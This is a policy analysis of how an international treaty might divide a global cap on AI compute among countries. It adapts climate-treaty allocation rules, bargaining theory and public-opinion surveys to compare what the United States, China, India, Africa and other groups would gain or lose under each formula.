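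A long transition is also harder to justify than it was for carbon. Power plants and steel mills last for decades, and Raupach and Davis calculated that the equipment already in use would emit about half of what a 2°C limit allows. AI chips may last about four years. A ten-year convergence would reduce the American allowance each year by about 9% of its original size, and after the first few years operators could make most of the cuts by not replacing worn-out chips. Buildings and power contracts last longer, and other countries would need time to build, but neither seems to justify waiting 30 years.

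Giving countries equal shares in the future doesn't make up for unequal shares before then. Gignac and Matthews proposed tracking each country's carbon debt, which is its total emissions over the years minus its equal per capita share of the world's emissions over the same years. From 1990 to 2013, the United States built up a debt of more than 100 billion tons and India a credit of more than 75 billion.

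An AI treaty could start such an account on the day it took effect, which would avoid arguments about compute companies used before the limit. During a ten-year convergence, the United States would hold on average 34 percentage points more of the cap than its equal per capita share. At a rent of $1 an hour, it would owe about $119 billion a year for the excess. Congress would be unlikely to agree to that, but even partial payment would make a slow transition easier for poor states to accept.

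### A guaranteed minimum

A treaty could instead give every state a minimum and divide the remaining permits by another rule:

state's permits = minimum + (cap − sum of all minimums) × share under the other rule

The IMF does something similar with votes. It divides about 5.5% of them equally among its members and ties the rest to their quotas.

Suppose the minimum is one H100-equivalent per 1,000 people, the same as the threshold in the earlier example. Under a cap of 40 million permits, providing this minimum for the whole world would take 8.2 million. If states divided the rest by present use, sub-Saharan Africa would get about 1.3 million permits in total, and the United States would get 23.2 million, compared with 28.8 million under pure grandfathering.

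Topping up only the states that fall short would take far fewer permits from everyone else, 1.9 million in total. Sub-Saharan Africa would still get about 1.3 million permits and India about 1.5 million, and the American allowance would be 27.4 million. The true transfer would be somewhat larger, because some countries in the rest-of-the-world group fall below the minimum even though the group as a whole does not.

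The top-up has a drawback if states update their shares according to use. A state that built enough data centers to go from 0.2 to 0.8 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people would get no extra permits, since the treaty was already bringing it up to 1. If every state got the minimum first, new capacity would always add permits. That version also gives more permits to China, Europe and India, so it might attract more support even though it leaves fewer for the United States.

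For any given cap, guaranteeing a minimum for every person is equivalent to using a weighted blend. With a cap of 40 million permits, the minimum takes 8.2 million, or 20.5% of the total, so the result is the same as a blend that gives population a weight of 0.205. The two methods give different results when the cap changes. The table divides the remaining permits in proportion to economic output at market exchange rates.

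| Group | Cap of 40 million (%) | Cap of 20 million (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6 | 17.1 |
| China | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| European Union | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| India | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Gulf states | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Rest of the world | 33.5 | 35.0 |

With a fixed minimum, halving the cap would cut the American allowance by 60%, from 8.6 million permits to 3.4 million, and Sub-Saharan Africa's by only about a fifth, from 1.8 million to 1.5 million. Under an ordinary blend, both would lose half. A fixed minimum protects poor states when the cap is tight, but it would give rich states another reason to argue for raising the cap.

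### Claims that add up to too much

All of these formulas require states to agree on which facts count. Another approach lets each state make its own claim, on whatever grounds it likes, and uses a rule only to reconcile the claims. Economists call reconciling them a claims problem. The standard example is a bankrupt company that can't repay all its creditors.

Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, which drew on ancient and medieval disputes. Four rules are especially common:

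- The proportional rule cuts every claim by the same percentage.
- Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed.
- Equal losses takes the same amount off every claim, except that nobody goes below zero.
- The Talmud rule aims first to give everyone half of their claim. While there is too little for that, it divides the total by equal awards, with half of each claim as the limit. Once everyone has half, it divides the remainder so that losses are as equal as possible.

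The last rule comes from a puzzle in the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. If the estate is worth 300, they receive 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional, but if it is worth 100, they receive equal amounts. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, scholars argued for about 1,500 years over what method could produce these numbers, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found one in the 1980s.

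The table applies the four rules to states that claim 60, 30 and 10 units. In the last column, the state that claimed 30 asks for 60 instead.

| Rule | Cap of 70 | Cap of 40 | Cap of 70, with the second claim doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42, 21, 7 | 24, 12, 4 | 32.3, 32.3, 5.4 |
| Equal awards | 30, 30, 10 | 15, 15, 10 | 30, 30, 10 |
| Equal losses | 50, 20, 0 | 35, 5, 0 | 35, 35, 0 |
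| Talmud | 47.5, 17.5, 5 | 20, 15, 5 | 32.5, 32.5, 5 |

Equal awards favors small claimants, while equal losses favors large ones. Thomson reports a proof that no other rule divides the total more evenly than equal awards. If states claimed the compute they already run, the United States would be the largest claimant and would want equal losses, which could leave most of Africa with nothing. If they based their claims on population, India and China would be the largest claimants and would do best under equal losses. The treaty's wording could matter, because "equal shares" and "equal cuts" both sound fair, but in the example with a cap of 70, the first gives the largest claimant 30 units and the second gives it 50.

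Guaranteed minimums can also favor large claimants in this theory. A claimant's "minimal right" is what would be left if everyone else got their full claim. With a cap of 70, the state that claims 60 has a minimal right to 30 units, and the other two have none.

Suppose each of the seven groups claims the largest of its present share, its population share and its share of output at market rates. The United States then claims 72% of the cap, the European Union 18% and sub-Saharan Africa 15.5%. The claims add up to about 182% of the cap. Under the proportional rule, the United States would get 39.6%, the European Union 9.9%, India 9.8%, China 9.5% and sub-Saharan Africa 8.5%. China would get less than under any of the three rules alone, because all three of its shares are large but none is very large.

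### Inflated claims and redrawn borders

*The global carbon budget* (Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) compares ways to divide a budget of 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide among four regions for 2000 to 2050. Together the regions claim 2,736 billion tons, which is what they would emit in a scenario of heavy fossil fuel use. Under equal losses, Asia would get 570 billion tons and the former communist economies would get nothing. Under equal awards, each would get 250 billion.

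Giménez-Gómez and colleagues recommend the Talmud rule because it is the only one of the four that meets all seven of their principles. One principle is that the result should be the same whether negotiators divide the emissions or the cuts. But none of the principles concerns population or need. In their example, the rule gives 283 billion tons each to Asia, to the rich countries, and to Africa and Latin America combined, even though Asia has more than half of the world's people.

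The result also depends on how claimants are grouped. Splitting one region in two can change the other regions' allocations, although Giménez-Gómez and colleagues write that it would not. By their own figures, if Asia made two equal claims instead of one, the Talmud rule would give the two halves 425 billion tons between them instead of 283 billion, leaving less for the other regions. Large claimants also gain by splitting up under equal awards, whereas small ones gain by joining together under equal losses. The European Union would want to claim as 27 states under equal awards and might prefer to claim as one under equal losses. Only the proportional rule gives a group the same total whether its members claim together or separately.

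Giménez-Gómez and colleagues argue that one advantage of this approach is that governments don't have to agree in advance on what makes a claim valid. This is also its greatest weakness, because a government that can claim anything will exaggerate. In the earlier table, the state that doubled its claim gained 11 units under the proportional rule and 15 under either equal losses or the Talmud rule. It gained nothing under equal awards, because its award was already as large as anyone's. But the smallest state could gain by exaggerating under that rule. If it claimed 30 units instead of 10, each of the three states would get 23.3.

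Ignoring any part of a claim that exceeds the whole cap would hardly help. Every state could still claim the whole cap, and any rule that treats equal claims equally would then give Tuvalu as much as India. To prevent this, negotiators would have to limit claims to something that inspectors could check, such as chips, people or output, which would reopen the argument over which of these should count.

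Experiments suggest that people's sense of a fair division depends on what they think they are dividing. In a study Thomson describes, participants who divided a bankrupt firm's assets among its investors tended toward proportional division, while those who divided a pension shortfall among retirees tended toward more equal division. American negotiators would presumably describe the cap as a loss to investors who had paid for chips, and African negotiators as a limit on what people need.

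### How far apart are the results?

The most thorough comparison of this kind, again for carbon, is *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg et al., 2019). It calculates national budgets for 2011 to 2100 under several rules, all for the same world total of roughly 1,000 billion tons. The American budget ranged from 160 billion tons, about 30 years of emissions at the 2010 rate, to less than minus 300 billion. A negative budget means a country would have to remove carbon from the air or pay others to emit less. The lowest figures came from a version of Greenhouse Development Rights, which gave China and India together more than 80% of the world's budget.

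Shares of an AI cap can't be negative under the rules considered here, but they vary widely. Among the single rules, the American share ranges from zero, under the index that counts a shortage of doctors, to 72%. The weighted blends and guaranteed minimums in this section narrow that range only somewhat, to between 17% and 69%. Under a cap of 40 million permits, each percentage point is 400,000 permits.

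The details of a rule can matter almost as much as the rule itself. Van den Berg's team found that under Greenhouse Development Rights, counting historical emissions from 1990 instead of 1850 would raise the budgets of the United States and the European Union by 90 to 100 billion tons each. Under a rule based on ability to pay, India's budget would be 40 billion tons larger if GDP were measured at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power. Under a GDP-weighted AI cap, India would prefer purchasing power, because a higher measured GDP would bring it more permits instead of larger cuts.

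There is also no obvious way to choose the weight in a blend. Van den Berg's team considered weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for population. To settle such choices, the team surveyed its own members, who came from many countries, and used the most common answer as the default, which for the blend was 0.5. For compute, raising population's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the American share from 52% to 25% and increase India's from 7% to 13%.

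## Which formula could the necessary states accept?

A cap would need the consent of every state that could wreck it on its own, and of enough others to stop AI work from moving to states the cap doesn't cover. Whether governments accept a formula will depend partly on how fair it seems and partly on what they expect to happen if they refuse.

### Whose consent does a cap need?

A global cap needs both the United States and China. The United States has enough AI compute to exceed most plausible caps by itself. China has far less, but no American government is likely to accept a limit while China builds without one.

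A few other states matter because they control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals, silicon wafers and tools used to make chips. If these states allowed sales only to members of the agreement, a government outside it would struggle to expand its computing capacity.

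Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together have about 7% of the world's economic output but less than 3% of its people, so a GDP-weighted rule would give them nearly three times as many permits as equal per capita shares. Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, because China claims the island and objects to its joining treaties as a state. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific gets around this by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. China might tolerate a similar arrangement for chips, though far more is at stake.

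States that could host data centers evading the cap matter more than their present compute suggests. The Gulf states have little AI compute now, but the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could eventually use half of a cap of 40 million units. Malaysia and other countries with spare power and good connections could also host large sites.

Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks the electricity to run enough AI inference to threaten a cap soon. Its governments would have good reasons to want a larger share but little bargaining power to insist on one.

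### What would happen without a treaty?

A government's present share is only a rough guide to what it would accept. A state whose share is growing will want more than it has today, while one that expects to fall behind may settle for less. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory, published in 1950, starts from each side's fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. If two equally strong bargainers can compensate each other freely, they split the gain from agreeing:

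state's result = its fallback + ½ × (joint value of the deal − sum of both fallbacks)

Suppose unrestricted competition, with all its risks, is worth 50 to the United States and 20 to China, and a treaty would be worth 100 to them together. If they split the gain of 30 equally, the United States ends up with 65 and China with 35. If China is catching up and its fallback without a treaty is 30 instead of 20, the result is 60 and 40. If the United States can cut off enough chips to reduce China's fallback to 10, the result is 70 and 30.

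Export controls therefore affect the division even if the negotiators never discuss them. Forecasts also affect it. If the American government thinks it could get 60 without a deal and the Chinese government thinks it could get 45, no division of 100 would satisfy both, because together they expect 105. This is true even if one forecast is badly wrong.

Fairness can shift the result. Lange, Löschel and colleagues, in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, add fairness arguments to Nash's model. For two parties and one fairness rule, the parties settle where:

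a₁ ÷ s₁ + L × (f₁ − s₁) = a₂ ÷ s₂ + L × (f₂ − s₂)

Here *s* is a party's share of the gain from agreeing, *a* is its bargaining strength, *f* is the share the fairness rule would give it, and *L* measures how strongly the parties back that rule. If the strengths are 3 and 1 and nobody backs a fairness rule, the stronger party gets 75% of the gain. If the parties back a rule that would give it 20%, with *L* equal to 2, its share falls to about 65%. In this model, fairness arguments help the weaker party but only partly offset the stronger party's bargaining strength.

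States must be willing to stay in the agreement as well as sign it, because no world court can make them stay. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett studied which environmental treaties could be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose each of ten states can limit its AI use at a cost of $10 billion, and each state's limit gives every state safety worth $4 billion. If all ten take part, each gains a net $30 billion. But a state that left would still get $36 billion of safety from the other nine and pay nothing, so states would keep leaving until only three remained. If one of those three left, the limits would cost the other two more than they gained. The treaty would then end and no state would benefit, so all three would stay.

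Lange and colleagues call such models' predictions relatively pessimistic, and cite research finding that a single fairness rule does little to improve them. Penalties can do more. In the example, all ten states would stay if a departing state would lose more than $6 billion from being cut off from chips. The Montreal Protocol used this method by restricting trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members. Its success is a strong argument for getting the chip suppliers into an AI treaty early.

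### A formula designed for consent

Bosetti and Frankel (2012), in *Politically Feasible Emissions Targets to Attain 460 ppm CO2 Concentrations*, designed a climate formula around what governments might accept. They started from a stalemate in which the United States would not take on binding targets unless China and other large developing countries did so at the same time, and those countries would not make cuts until rich countries had gone first. Bosetti and Frankel proposed that all countries accept binding targets together, but that developing countries' first targets match the emissions they would have had anyway. Developing countries could still profit immediately by cutting emissions cheaply and selling the spare permits.

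Later targets depend on three adjustments:

- The Progressive Reductions Factor asks less of poorer countries. It starts from the cut the European Union accepted at Kyoto and reduces it by about 1.4 percentage points for every 10% by which a country's income per person is lower than the Union's.
- The Latecomer Catch-up Factor pulls countries back toward their 1990 emissions, so that they don't gain by increasing emissions before they join. It equals 0.54 − 0.773 × log(current emissions ÷ 1990 emissions). With natural logarithms, a country whose emissions had tripled would get a target about 27% lower.
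- The Gradual Equalization Factor applies from about 2050. Every five years it closes a tenth of the gap between a country's emissions per person and the world average.

Bosetti and Frankel then tested whether the targets stayed within two limits: no country should lose more than 1% of its income over the century, with future losses discounted, or more than 5% in any single period. They assume that a country facing higher costs would leave and that the agreement would collapse as a result. Companies that expected this would not invest in clean technology even at the start.

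An earlier version of the plan met both limits while keeping carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to 500 parts per million. Under the stricter goal of 460, costs exceeded both limits. Average costs rose to 1.39% of world output, and China and the Middle East and North Africa each lost more than 2%, while sub-Saharan Africa gained more than 3% from selling permits. Late in the century, losses in China and the former Soviet bloc exceeded 11% in the worst periods, even with special terms for both.

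A tighter AI cap would probably cause the same problem, since every state would have to give up more and fewer divisions would keep them all in the agreement. But Bosetti and Frankel's limits would be hard to apply. By the earlier estimates, buying permits under equal per capita shares would cost the United States only about 0.1% of its output a year, well within the 1% limit. American leaders would worry much more about slower growth and a smaller military lead than about that expense, and nobody can price those losses reliably.

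The starting point would be even harder to copy. Bosetti and Frankel propose that independent experts forecast each country's emissions and update the forecasts every five years. AI compute is growing so fast that a five-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and governments would press for high forecasts. The latecomer adjustment is easier to copy, since a treaty could tie shares partly to a past date.

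### What do people think is fair?

Governments also need support at home. Surveys about dividing the costs of climate policy suggest how people might judge an AI formula, although none of the surveys below asked about AI.

People who work on climate policy expect governments to choose the fairness rule that suits them. Lange and colleagues surveyed participants in the climate talks in 2004, and 230 of the roughly 1,500 people contacted took part. About 61% thought the United States would strongly support emission rights in proportion to current emissions, while 29% thought the same of the bloc of developing countries that includes China. For equal rights per person, the figures were 36% and 60%. The cost of each rule helped explain the positions that respondents attributed to the United States, the European Union and Russia, but not those they attributed to developing countries. The survey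 measured respondents' perceptions of governments' positions, not what governments proposed, and only about 4% of respondents lived in the United States.

Ordinary citizens seem to favor their own countries too. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities, who chose between rules for sharing the cost of a 60% cut in emissions. Each choice included a cost to the respondent's household, which made it possible to estimate how much people would pay for the rule they preferred. The table gives these amounts per household per year, adjusted for purchasing power and measured against the average of the four rules.

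| Countries pay more if they have | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| High current emissions | +$22 | −$154 |
| High income | +$9 | +$90 |
| High past emissions | −$9 | +$141 |
| High emissions per person | −$22 | −$78 |

The Chinese ranking exactly matches what each rule would cost countries like China, and the American ranking nearly matches what each would cost the United States. Many Chinese respondents disliked the rule based on an equal right to emit because it would have been expensive for them, though Chinese officials might be expected to favor it. An equal per capita rule for AI would bring China more permits, so Chinese opinion of it could easily be different.

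Charging by income came second in both countries, and Carlsson and colleagues see faint hope of compromise in that. But this ranking doesn't show support for a GDP-weighted rule, because asking rich countries to pay more for a cut is almost the opposite of giving them more permits.

This bias may depend on people knowing which country is theirs. Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, found that American and Chinese students tended to think the fair division was the one that helped their own country. When the researchers disguised the problem and the countries, students' judgments no longer followed national interest. Negotiators can't use this method directly because they will know which country they represent. But they could ask an independent panel to choose a formula before anyone calculates the shares.

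A much larger survey, reported in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025), asked 40,680 people in 20 countries how to divide a global carbon budget. In every country, a majority supported equal shares per person, including at least 84% of those who weren't indifferent. Grandfathering was the least popular option in all 20.

The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and the American answers in *A Fair Share*. Carlsson and colleagues made people choose between rules and told them what share of the cost would fall on different groups of countries. Fabre and colleagues asked about the rules for dividing the budget without stating what each would cost. They also asked about a global carbon tax that would pay everyone an equal income, which should have much the same effect as equal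 emission rights. That question mentioned the costs, and support in high-income countries was 28 percentage points lower than for the carbon budget with tradable national shares.

A scheme can keep majority support even when people are told its cost. In later surveys of 8,000 people, Fabre and colleagues explained that a scheme with equal emission rights would leave the average person in a rich country worse off, and 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported it. When the researchers asked people to sign a petition, which the researchers would report to the head of state's office, support fell by seven points among Europeans and hardly changed among Americans. An equal per capita rule for AI might therefore be less unpopular in rich countries than their governments assume, at least until opponents campaigned against it.

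Cost seems to matter more than the fairness rule. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical climate treaties. Raising a treaty's cost from 0.5% to 2% of national output made people about 25 percentage points less likely to choose it. Replacing a rule under which only rich countries paid with one based on emissions made them five to seven points more likely to choose it, and a rule under which all countries paid but rich ones paid more had a similar effect.

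Support also rose with the number of members. A treaty with 80 countries did nine points better than one with 20, and a treaty with 160 did 15 points better. Membership mattered especially to people who cared most about cutting emissions, which suggests they thought a wider treaty would work better. Voters who liked the idea of a cap might therefore still object to an agreement between only a few states. A small penalty for missing targets slightly increased support, while a large one reduced it.

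Negotiators seem willing to mix rules. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, asked 329 climate delegates from 112 countries to divide 100 points among seven rules and a category for their own suggestions. Fewer than 3% put all their points on one rule, and more than 80% gave some to at least half of the options. But grandfathering and equal per capita shares each got no points from over a quarter of delegates. These were the two rules delegates most often left out, and a formula based on present use and population would combine them.

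Equal per capita shares received about 20% of the points from European delegates but less than 10% from most groups of developing countries, which preferred to charge those who had emitted the most. This is the reverse of what we would expect from simple self-interest. An earlier paper, *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (Lange, Vogt and Ziegler, 2006), also found stronger support for equal shares in the long run among people from richer countries. Perhaps they like the principle when it won't cost them anything soon. The later study included no delegates from India, whose government has defended equal shares for decades.

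### What governments have said about sharing AI

Many governments say that more countries should have access to AI, but none has publicly proposed dividing a limited total. The United States wants other countries to buy American systems, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. A White House official told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Its later talks with China suggest some flexibility about safety, but not about how to divide a cap.

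China presents itself as the champion of wider access. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, called for more computing infrastructure and for help to developing countries. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization that might be based in Shanghai. The organization could later administer quotas, but China proposed it mainly to spread AI and coordinate rules.

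India also used its summit to promote access. The final declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, supported voluntary ways to share AI resources. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy called for investment in data centers, data and skills. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Many members of the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, co-sponsored a Chinese-led United Nations resolution in 2024 on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. AI capacity building was also on the agenda of the UN's 2026 dialogue in Geneva, which didn't cover military AI.

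Governments that support wider access could easily come to oppose a cap. A government asking for its first large data center may see a limit on the world's total as a way to keep it behind, whatever share it is promised. It might accept the limit if the treaty also guaranteed chips, electricity or money. Nigeria, for example, could reasonably prefer a fund that built one working data center to a large allocation of permits it couldn't use.

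### Six formulas compared

The table compares each formula with a rough guess at what states could expect without a treaty. The guess assumes that China stays at 10% and that about half of the shift toward other countries implied by projects planned through 2030 happens. The figures for India, the Gulf states and the rest of the world are especially uncertain. Gains and losses are in percentage points of the world's compute, counted by location, and output is measured at market exchange rates.

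| Group | Expected share without a treaty (%) | Present use | Population | Output | Low-income index | 75% present use, 25% population | Equal thirds: use, population, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62 | +10 | −57.8 | −35.9 | −61.3 | −6.9 | −27.9 |
| China | 10 | 0 | +7.2 | +6.6 | −1.1 | +1.8 | +4.6 |
| European Union | 3 | 0 | +2.5 | +15.0 | −1.7 | +0.6 | +5.8 |
| India | 4 | −2 | +13.8 | −0.5 | +18.2 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
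| Gulf states | 7 | −5 | −6.3 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.3 | −0.1 | +15.2 | +1.4 | +42.6 | +3.7 | +5.5 |
| Rest of the world | 13.7 | −2.9 | +25.4 | +18.4 | +10.2 | +4.2 | +13.6 |

No formula could give every group a larger share. States that lose share would sign only if the treaty gave them something else, such as protection from dangerous AI, payments or access to chips. The United States would have to decide whether a limit on everyone else's AI is worth the share it would give up. It might accept a loss of seven percentage points, but it is hard to imagine an American president accepting a loss of 58, or two-thirds of the Senate approving it.

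Grandfathering, by contrast, would leave the United States with a larger share than it could otherwise expect to keep, at the expense of countries whose data centers are still under construction. China would gain nothing even if its share were stagnant, and would lose if that share were growing.

The blend with 25% for population is the most promising of the six, because it requires the least of the United States while still giving China, India and Africa something. But its appeal to China depends on how much compute China expects to have without a treaty. If Chinese leaders expected 15% of the world's total, the blend would give them three percentage points less, and they would have reason to demand a greater weight for population or output, or an end to some export controls. Raising the weight on a fixed schedule could help, because China would get more later and the United States would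 not have to idle as many chips at the start.

The European Union and the four chip suppliers would do much better with a formula that counted output, but the United States would do much worse. With equal thirds, it would lose 28 points. Giving extra permits only to the chip suppliers would take much less from the United States. Those four states could receive another 2% of the cap, or 800,000 permits, in exchange for agreeing not to sell to non-members.

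The Gulf states lose under all six formulas because they have few people and most of their large data centers are still only planned. They are also among the states best able to host data centers that evade the cap. Giving them a larger share per resident would be hard to justify to India. But if AI use counted toward the share of the user's country, data centers in Abu Dhabi could grow by using permits from their foreign users' governments.

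### Should the United States and China agree first?

The case for starting with the United States and China is that together they have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and two governments can bargain in private and trade concessions on other matters, which is hard to do in a meeting of 193 states. The two countries announced their climate goals together in November 2014, which helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement a year later.

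They would still need a ratio, and the possible rules give very different ones.

| Rule | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | 88 | 12 |
| 75% present use, 25% population | 82 | 18 |
| Output at market exchange rates | 61 | 39 |
| Output at purchasing power parity | 43 | 57 |
| Population | 20 | 80 |

The ratio based on output at market rates is close to the 5:3 that Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty and later rejected. China would probably also resist any fixed ratio that made its inferior position permanent. A schedule of revisions might matter to China as much as the initial ratio.

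A treaty between the two would not last long if other countries stayed out. Those countries now have about 8 million H100-equivalents. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent pace for the world, it would pass 50 million in two years, more than the entire cap of 40 million. Growth that fast is plausible because chipmakers would have lost their biggest customers and would be looking for new ones, and American cloud companies would have strong reason to build abroad. The two governments could prevent this only with the chip suppliers' help or by counting their companies' foreign data centers against their own quotas.

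Excluding other countries would also make the treaty look like an attempt by two powers to keep AI for themselves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar objection. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while all other members agreed not to acquire them. Almost every country eventually joined, which shows that two rivals can start a nearly universal agreement. But India called the treaty discriminatory, never signed it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. India could do more damage to a cap on inference, because it has a large software industry and is planning some of the world's biggest data centers.

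Wider membership also seems to make voters more willing to accept costly policies. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, by Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, found that people were more willing to bear the costs of climate policies when other countries contributed too. American voters asked to accept slower or more expensive AI would want to know that Europe, India and the Gulf states faced limits as well.

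The two governments could first agree on the cap and their own ratio, while reserving part of the cap for other states from the start. Under the blend that gives population a 25% weight, they would keep about 67% of the cap and leave the rest for other states. They could have the treaty take effect only once the chip suppliers and states with, say, 95% of the world's AI compute had joined, so that neither power would have to limit its own inference while other countries expanded theirs.

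Bringing in the poorest countries by raising every group to the minimum of one H100-equivalent per 1,000 people would take just under 5% of a 40 million unit cap. India would be harder to satisfy, because the blend would give it only about a third of its equal per capita share. Indian negotiators would probably want a fixed date for a larger share and a guarantee that India could buy the chips to use it.
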